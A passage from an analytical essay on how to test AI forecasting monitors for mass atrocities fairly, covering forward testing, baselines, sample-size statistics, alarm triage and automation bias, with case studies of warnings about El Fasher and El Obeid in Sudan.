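A forward test avoids leakage because nobody knows the outcomes yet. On the first day of each month, the monitor gives every country a probability, and the operator locks the file of forecasts. An outside body can hold a copy, or the operator can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The forecasts stay secret until the scoring date, so they can't prompt an intervention that makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

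If the monitor gives a credible warning of a massacre, it would be unethical for the operator to keep it secret to avoid affecting the test results. The test plan should name someone who can pass on such a warning and record that they did.

The monitor runs alongside the Early Warning Project's current list and some simple baselines. One baseline could be that list with any country that has a coup moved up. If it does as well as the monitor, the language model adds nothing. Another could be the same language model given only the countries' names, to show whether the monitor uses the news at all. Similar baselines exposed the weakness of the models in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, where GPT-4o scored the same as a rule that flagged every case.

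Equal list length is hard to enforce when lists change during the year. A monitor that always flags 30 countries but replaces three of them each month could flag 63 different countries in a year. If an onset counts as a hit when the country was on the list at any time that year, 63 countries chosen at random would catch 38 percent of onsets, compared with 18 percent for a fixed list of 30. An onset should therefore count as a hit only if the country was on the list at a set time, such as the first day of the month before the killing began.

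The evaluator also has to choose the record of events before the test. The recall that Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) measured depended on which record they used, so an evaluator who chose afterwards could pick the one that gave the best result. The Early Warning Project's onset dates give only the year, which is too coarse for measuring lead time. A test could instead use the day on which a campaign passed 100 deaths, according to a named database as it stood on a named closing date.

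| Measure | Rule to fix in advance | What one year can show |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, 30 countries each | Which day's list counts | Almost nothing, from about two onsets |
| Precision, 30 countries each | Whether to count countries or country-months | Almost nothing, for the same reason |
| Lead time | Which alarm starts the clock and which death toll stops it | One or two examples |
| Alarms per month | Whether a repeated alarm counts again | A good estimate |
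| Calibration | Sum of all probabilities against the number of onsets | Only large errors |

One year of results can show that a monitor's probabilities are far too high. Suppose the probabilities for the year add up to seven expected onsets and only two occur. If the forecasts were right, the chance of two or fewer onsets would be about 3 percent.

If the monitor and the ranking each list 30 countries, their false-alarm counts will differ little. With two onsets a year, raising recall from two-thirds to 80 percent increases yearly hits from 1.3 to 1.6 and reduces false alarms only from 28.7 to 28.4. The evaluator should also find the shortest list that lets the monitor match the ranking's recall. A monitor that caught two-thirds of onsets with 15 countries instead of 30 would cut false alarms by more than half.

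### How many onsets a test needs

Suppose the ranking catches two-thirds of onsets and the monitor really catches 80 percent. An ordinary test that compares two separate groups of onsets, with recall $r_1$ in one and $r_2$ in the other, needs this many in each:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)\right]}{(r_2-r_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The test needs about 170 onsets per system, which would take more than 80 years to observe at two a year.

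Scoring both systems on the same onsets can reduce this. Onsets that both catch or both miss don't help to separate them, so a paired test looks only at those that exactly one system catches. If these make up a share $d$ of all onsets, and $\delta$ is the difference in recall (0.133 here), the number needed is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Relationship between the systems | Caught only by the monitor | Caught only by the ranking | Onsets needed | Years at two a year |
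|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches everything the ranking does | 13% | 0% | 57 | 28 |
| Monitor loses a few | 18% | 5% | 101 | 50 |
| Errors are independent | 27% | 13% | 174 | 87 |

Pairing saves up to two-thirds of the time, but only if the monitor hardly ever misses an onset that the ranking catches. A monitor that starts from the ranking and adjusts it is less likely to miss such onsets than one that forecasts from the news alone.

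It would take about nine years to show that even a perfect monitor catches more onsets than the ranking. For a significant result in an exact paired test, the monitor would have to catch at least six onsets that the ranking missed and miss none that the ranking caught. The ranking misses about one onset in three, so six misses would take about 18 onsets, and there are about two onsets a year.

A monitor's false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the share of mass killings it catches, because nearly all of the 2,016 country-months in a year are quiet. If a monitor wrongly flags 28 of them, its false-positive rate is 1.4 percent, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The margin is wider if the same few countries account for most of the alarms. One year of testing is therefore enough to reject a monitor that would raise 100 false alarms a year, but not to show that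 a monitor with fewer false alarms catches more mass killings.

Officials can make some decisions before a monitor's results are statistically significant. Using a monitor to choose which countries an analyst reads about carries little risk, so a low false-alarm count and a few good examples may be enough. Sending a mission based only on the monitor's warning would require evidence that no test could produce for decades.

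### Testing on more common events

An evaluator can get results sooner by scoring a more common event, such as a month in which armed groups kill at least 25 civilians in a country after a year below that level. The Uppsala program records deliberate killing of civilians separately from battles, and von der Maase used its monthly figures from 1990 onwards. If 40 such months occurred each year (an assumed number), a paired test would take 1.5 to 4.5 years.

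A monitor could get better at predicting common, small raids without getting better at predicting rare mass killings. Suppose two of the 40 episodes grow into mass killings. If the monitor catches 32 of the 40 and the ranking catches 27, all five extra hits could be raids that stopped after a few weeks. The monitor's precision would also look far better across all episodes than for mass killings alone. And a mass killing that starts on a huge scale, as in Rwanda, may have different warning signs from one that grows out of small raids.

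Total conflict deaths would supply even more data but would be a worse substitute. Iacus and colleagues counted 77 countries with at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. Ukraine alone had 57,166 deaths, so a test on total deaths would mostly measure how well a system tracks existing wars. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* reports that its models were better at predicting where people would die than when, and an atrocity monitor mainly needs to improve the timing.

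Researchers can use statistical models, which are not trained on later news, to check whether forecasting smaller death tolls is a good substitute test for forecasting mass killing. They could score several such models on past data at thresholds of 25, 100 and 1,000 civilian deaths. The more closely the models' rankings at 25 and 1,000 deaths match, the better a monitor's score at 25 indicates how well it would forecast mass killing. The 100-death threshold is a useful compromise because the Early Warning Project already uses it to date an onset.

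### The VIEWS competitions

Conflict researchers have already run open tests of forecasts made before the events. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) describes the first VIEWS competition, in which entrants forecast changes in violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021 and an outside committee judged the forecasts. A forecast of no change beat most of the models on common measures.

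*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a second round in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state, from July 2024 to June 2025. The teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024, and the organisers stored them until the outcomes were known, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024). The teams had to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 percent chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first would alarm an official.

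Hegre and colleagues published the measures and the scoring code in advance. They later added some simple benchmarks on the advice of a committee that included forecasting experts, a German foreign ministry official and a former UN humanitarian official. They did not use these benchmarks to rank the teams, because the teams had not known about them from the start.

Results from a single year can be misleading, as the benchmarks show. The table gives their average error in country forecasts on the competition's main measure, where lower is better.

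| Benchmark | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Latest known month continues | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Range of the past 12 months | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random months from any country | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

In 2019, assuming that the latest month's death toll would continue was more than twice as good as predicting no deaths, but in 2023 it was almost 13 times as bad. In 2022, random draws from world history beat everything else. Because the results varied so much from year to year, the organisers also asked for forecasts of 2018 to 2023 and planned to give them about the same weight as forecasts of the real future. That was reasonable for statistical models, but with language models it would bring back the leakage problem.

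The format has continued. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) mentions a public leaderboard for the German-funded challenge and a new one that Canada's defence department runs with VIEWS as technical partner. A version for atrocities could keep the deadline, committee and benchmarks, but it would need to score forecasts of civilian killings and publish only hashes of those forecasts until the forecast period ended.

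### Withdrawn forecasts and changed models

The Atrocity Forecasting Project produced a forecast for 2024–26 on 1 February 2024 and posted it soon afterwards. The researchers then found a data error, removed the forecast, and replaced it with a new run on 25 February. They disclosed the error and published the data and code for the new run. But their forecast page doesn't show the withdrawn ranking, so readers can't tell from that page which countries changed rank.

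Correcting the error was right, but in a forward test the operator should keep every forecast, mark the faulty one as withdrawn, and score both it and the corrected version. Otherwise, an operator could claim to find errors mainly in forecasts that were turning out badly. A government that acted on the list in mid-February would also need to know what the list contained at the time.

Reproducing a forecast requires a record of how it was made. For each run, Ma and colleagues log the questions, the model and its cut-off date, the search limits, the instructions, the leak filter and the scoring rules. An atrocity monitor should also save every article it read and the alarm threshold.

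Changes to any of these can alter the results. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* of 39 developers concluded that when everyone uses leading models, the instructions and tools around the model make a much larger difference. Statistical systems change too. PRIO reports that VIEWS forecasts now come from entirely rewritten software.

Before switching to a new model, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same news for several months. Three months would give 504 pairs of country forecasts, enough to show that the new version flags, say, 45 countries instead of 30. The operator can then reset the threshold before anyone sees the extra alarms. The operator should also repeat the bias tests and the check against documented attacks, since a model that forecasts better may still code one side's attacks less accurately.

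An operator could avoid these changes by keeping one model whose weights are free to download, but by the end of a nine-year test it would be badly out of date. No single version is likely to be tested on more than a few onsets, so the long record will cover a series of models scored under the same rules. The operator should report each version's results separately as well as the total, so that readers don't treat an early model's successes as evidence that its replacement works.

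## Deciding who checks an alarm and what follows

A false alarm does little harm if it only takes up an analyst's afternoon, but it can do a great deal if it leads a government to impose sanctions or frightens a town into fleeing across a front line. Since most alarms about new mass killings will be false, the operator has to decide before the first alarm who will check it and what that person may do about it.

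### A graded response

Under the cost rule, a weak alarm should trigger only steps that are cheap, private and easy to reverse. The table shows one way a government could arrange this.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
| More analysis | One alert above a low threshold, even from an untraced report | Duty analyst |
| Call to local contacts | A named place and threatened group, and a safe way to reach the contact | Head of the warning team |
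| Private diplomacy | Two reports with separate origins, or one report and physical evidence such as a satellite image | Regional director and ambassador |
| Public warning | Evidence that officials can publish without identifying a source, and a written judgement of how the perpetrators might react | Minister |
| Sanctions | Evidence linking named people to the violence, strong enough to survive a court challenge | Minister, with legal advice |
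| Force | Independent confirmation of an attack, a legal basis and a plan to protect civilians | Cabinet and, in most cases, the UN Security Council |

An analyst who calls people to check an alarm should try to reach more than one side, without telling any of them who else is talking. Victor Okorie, in the collection by Zapata and colleagues, warns that accounts based only on victims' stories may produce many false positives, and that accounts based only on perpetrators' stories may produce many false negatives.

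Following the steps in order would be too slow in a crisis like Iran's in January 2026, so a duty analyst should be able to phone a minister's office directly if the analyst records the reason. Every alarm should lapse after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless someone renews it. Otherwise old alarms pile up, and nobody can say whether they were wrong.

### From 100 alerts to three warnings

The hypothetical worldwide monitor described earlier raised about 100 alarms a year, of which 1.8 were correct. Suppose an analyst spends half an hour on each alarm and selects 20 for review. Each review takes two working days, including calls to local contacts. Three of the reviews lead to private warnings, and each warning takes 60 hours to draft, clear, deliver and follow up. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that staff keep 90 percent of the correct alarms at each of the two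 selections.

| Stage | Cases a year | Hours each | Total hours | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.8 | 98.2 | 2% |
| Analyst reviews | 20 | 16 | 320 | 1.6 | 18.4 | 8% |
| Private warnings | 3 | 60 | 180 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 49% |

The total is 550 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. Foreign governments would receive one or two false warnings a year instead of 98, and the correct warnings would cover 73 percent of onsets.

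Those results depend on reviewers discarding 81 percent of the false alarms at the first selection and 92 percent at the second while losing few correct alarms. If they kept only half of the correct alarms at each selection, a correct warning would go out about once every two years, and if they chose at random, about once every 18 years. Governments would receive three warnings a year in every case, so a low number of warnings doesn't show that the review works.

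Some weeks will also be busier than the average. If five reviews fell in the same week, they would take 80 hours, a full week's work for two analysts.

### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid.

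Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

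Neither study involved atrocity analysts, who have more time and less clear evidence. An analyst might still accept a monitor's fluent summary of an invented massacre, or stop following countries that the monitor never flags. The first selection carries the opposite danger. With 98 false alerts in every 100, an analyst who dismissed them all would almost always be right, and would soon dismiss them out of habit.

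As a safeguard, reviewers can read the original reports and write down their own probability before they see the monitor's. A second analyst can do the same without seeing the first one's answer. At an hour per review, this would add only 20 hours a year. Large disagreements show where more work would help.

The operator also needs to know how often staff dismiss correct alarms. Adding unannounced test cases to the queue would show this better than rechecking a tenth of the 80 discarded alerts, which would find a wrongly discarded one only about every 55 years. Some tests would be based on past killings with the details changed, and others on false reports. A supervisor would have to withdraw each test before anyone phoned a contact or briefed a diplomat.

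### How officials receive warnings

In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. De Franco's essay in the collection by Zapata and colleagues draws on a decade of research into seven conflicts that escalated to mass atrocities. Warnings were more persuasive when they were clear and specific and explained why the danger mattered to the recipient. Trust between warner and recipient also mattered, as did the warner's record.

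De Franco found no adequate arrangements for analysts and decision makers to meet regularly in any of the organisations studied, which included the British and American governments, the UN and the European Union. De Franco also questions the usual preference for the earliest possible warning, because an official already dealing with several crises may have no use for it. This weakens the case for a monitor whose main advantage is speed. An alert that gives only a country and a probability would also be less persuasive than one that names the threatened group and proposes a response.

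Other contributors doubt that better warnings would change much. Clionadh Raleigh questions whether more accurate and timely warnings lead to prevention. Paul Slovic describes psychological obstacles, including "psychic numbing", in which people's concern does not grow with the number of victims.

Many people in the field assume that repeated false alarms make officials stop listening. De Franco's emphasis on track record is consistent with this assumption, but the seven cases can't be used to test it because violence escalated in all of them. A test would need cases in which officials received warnings that proved wrong and then received more warnings.

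Research on weather gives some support. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of recent warnings had been false. LeClerc and Joslyn, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), had volunteers decide when to salt roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether they followed the advice, but adding a probability to the forecast improved their decisions.

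The claim is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on the officials who receive atrocity warnings. They differ from householders because they have staff, intelligence reports and political reasons to do nothing. The claim also can't explain cases where the warnings were good and governments still did little.

### El Fasher

In January 1994, the commander of UN peacekeepers in Rwanda cabled headquarters about an informant who described hidden weapons and orders to register Tutsi for killing. Headquarters refused permission to seize the weapons. Ledbury's *Preventing Mass Atrocities Through Early Warning* cites several studies which agree that there were warnings about Darfur in 2003–05 and that governments failed to respond adequately.

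El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, had even more warning. The most detailed account is Raymond's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a British parliamentary committee. Nathaniel Raymond runs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, which studies satellite images and public information. He criticises officials who did not take his advice, so this is one side's account, although an official review supports parts of it.

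In the summer of 2023, the lab was documenting the RSF's killing of Masalit civilians in West Darfur. Satellite evidence of burned settlements showed the attacks moving towards El Fasher. As many as 1.5 million people, mainly Fur and Zaghawa, were living in the city and nearby camps. By July, the lab had concluded that the RSF would probably attack the city, that the army could not or would not stop it, and that mass killing of Fur and Zaghawa people would follow. It expected the RSF to reach the city no earlier than the dry season, when pickup trucks could use the roads again.

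Raymond presented this to members of the UN Security Council that month. British diplomats asked what could prevent a massacre, and Raymond recommended sending a brigade of UN peacekeepers from South Sudan within four months. That would have required a new mandate, aircraft and field hospitals. Raymond admitted that the Council was unlikely to agree, and no brigade went.

In November 2023, the lab judged that an assault was imminent. Two months later, it declined further US government funding so that it could issue warnings independently. Its first independent public report, on 16 April 2024, identified arson in nine villages west of the city and declared that the siege had begun. The lab published nearly 70 reports during the siege. It also briefed British officials privately more than two dozen times from July 2023 onwards.

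Britain had a special responsibility because it drafts the Security Council's resolutions on Sudan. *UK aid to Sudan*, a review by Britain's aid watchdog, ICAI, describes a 2024 internal paper with four options for protecting civilians, including an international protection mechanism and support for local protection efforts. Officials chose the least ambitious option, which was to add protection to humanitarian aid, and gave an extra £10 million to the Red Cross. They told ICAI that they saw the value of local protection work but their team was too overstretched to take it on. According to Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025), the government had also received a warning that the city could fall amid ethnic cleansing and possible genocide.

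The Security Council did little more. In June 2024 it adopted a British resolution that asked the Secretary-General to recommend ways to protect civilians. In November, Russia vetoed a second resolution on protecting civilians that the other 14 members supported.

The RSF captured El Fasher in late October 2025. Britain called a Council session on 30 October, according to ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026). Raymond cites a UN finding that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days. The lab estimates that the RSF may have killed 60,000 by the end of November, based on local accounts, media reports and more than 150 apparent piles of bodies. PRIO puts the toll in the tens of thousands.

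Raymond believes governments could have prevented the massacre. Nobody can know whether a brigade would have arrived in time or held the city, but lack of information was not the reason governments didn't try.

The lab warned that an assault was imminent 23 months before the city fell, so a test that accepted only alarms from the final month would have counted the warning as false. But the siege began about five months after the warning, and an official who acted on it would have had time to prepare.

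### What a monitor could have added

An AI monitor could hardly have warned earlier than July 2023, but it might have supplied some facts sooner. The lab discovered in April 2024 that the RSF had in February captured an army base on the road to El Fasher. A monitor that scanned local Arabic sources might have found this within days, if anyone had posted about it. It could also have tracked other Sudanese cities while the lab concentrated on one.

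More modestly, a language model could have kept a list of each warning, the action proposed and the official response. ICAI found that short postings caused high staff turnover in Britain's Sudan office, and such a list could have kept new staff from having to start again. None of this would have changed Russia's vote, and a stream of extra alerts would have taken time from a team that was already short of it.

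### El Obeid and a warning without an end date

In June 2026, the RSF and its allies gathered near El Obeid, the largest city in the Kordofan region. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), an essay by Michelle Gavin of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists warnings from the US State Department, the UN's human rights chief and Secretary-General, and aid groups. Gavin argues that the world was about to repeat its mistake because no government able to pressure the RSF's foreign backers was willing to accept the consequences of doing so. In July, the International Criminal Court's deputy prosecutor told the Security Council, "We cannot say we did not know," as quoted in Arab News' *Why fears are growing that Sudan’s El-Obeid could become the next El-Fasher* (2026).

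By late October, no massacre like the one in El Fasher had followed. The warnings may have helped, but the RSF had also lost the highway between Khartoum and El Obeid in late July, as AFP reported in *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026). El Obeid was still not safe. Global Issues' *Civilians in Sudan’s El Obeid trapped between drones and incarceration* (2026) reports that UN investigators found that RSF drones were killing civilians and that the army's security units had arrested thousands of people and tortured detainees.

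An evaluator could call the June warning premature, successful or false. The choice would be easier if the people who issued it had stated what event they expected and in what period. The arrests also show why an analyst reviewing an alarm about one armed group should look at what its enemy is doing.

### The dangers of publishing

A public warning also reaches the people accused in it, and a detailed map could show them where civilians are sheltering or which road out of a city is still open. Publishing the location of a gap in the earth wall around El Fasher, for example, would have helped the RSF close it.

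Publication can expose sources too. In El Obeid, security units linked to the army have targeted people who do humanitarian, human rights and peace work. Only about 30 percent of the city's hospitals are still operating, so a report that quotes "a nurse at a working hospital" might identify someone. Removing a source's name is not enough if the report still gives the place, date and job. A language model could make identification easier by combining several anonymous accounts.

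A warning may also lead frightened people to leave in time, or to flee along roads that the attackers control. A community that hears its neighbours are planning a massacre may strike first. A false alarm could do as much damage in these ways as a correct one, so a public warning needs stronger evidence than a private one.

Even private diplomacy can alert perpetrators. In 1994, UN headquarters told its commander in Rwanda to share the informant's claims with President Habyarimana, although members of the president's party were involved in the preparations.

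Staying silent can also do harm. De Franco notes that officials sometimes leak reports or speak publicly after internal channels have failed, and Raymond's lab gave up government money so that it could publish. A reasonable compromise is to publish the region, the threatened group and the recommended action, and give exact locations only to people who can use them to protect civilians. When a warning might make people flee, local groups should hear it first because they know which routes are safe.

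### Institutions in late 2026

British campaigners want the government to be more open about how it gets from a warning to a decision. Lawyers, parliamentarians and policy advisers outside government produced the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes' *The Atrocity Crimes Review*, published on 13 October 2026. In *Atrocities do not begin with killing*, the group's chair, Kennedy, says the review found Britain's system for predicting atrocities opaque, inconsistently triggered and too closely tied to the analysis of armed conflict. Kennedy calls for published criteria for choosing which situations to assess, clear triggers for updating an assessment, and a reliable way for embassies and specialists to reach senior ministers. Kennedy also wants one minister to be responsible and departments to record how each risk affected their decisions.

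Kennedy thinks AI could be useful for spotting when hateful rhetoric, displacement or strikes on civilian infrastructure suddenly increase, if people with local knowledge check the results. The proposals would also widen the range of events a monitor has to detect. Kennedy wants the system to cover mass imprisonment and forced labour in peacetime. The Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes reports that almost one in five countries experienced mass atrocities, or a serious risk of them, between 2000 and 2020. If the events were more common, there would be fewer false alarms for each correct one, but reviewers could no longer use a death toll to decide which alarms were correct.

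A monitor could also have legal consequences. Kennedy explains that under the Genocide Convention, a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. An alert with a 2 percent chance of being right may not trigger that duty, but a completed review might. Written records of each decision would then matter to a court as well as to an evaluator, and some officials might prefer not to commission the review.

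The British government has acted on some of these concerns. Its July 2026 update to ICAI reports more than 15 extra staff for Sudan, including advisers on atrocity prevention. In February it helped found a coalition on atrocities in Sudan, which warned in the spring about the city of Dilling. But a speaker in a January debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026) complained that Britain still had no cross-government strategy for preventing atrocities. The Foreign Office has also moved to close its international humanitarian law unit, and the International Bar Association's human rights institute (IBAHRI) condemned the decision.

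The UN's genocide adviser works largely in private, and independent UN investigators do more of the public work on Sudan. The Human Rights Council's urgent debate on El Obeid in July led to their inquiry there, and the Council renewed their mandate in October, according to UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026). The investigators can document crimes and issue warnings but can't send peacekeepers or impose sanctions. They have called for the arms embargo to be extended from Darfur to all of Sudan, but the Security Council must agree, and any permanent member can veto it.

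The United States government has cut much of the staff who could have checked an alarm with people on the ground and proposed a response while more than a public statement was still possible. The State Department's conflict-prevention bureau no longer exists, and the government closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. The department can still issue public warnings, as it did over El Obeid, and Congress is considering a bipartisan bill aimed at the foreign powers fuelling Sudan's war.
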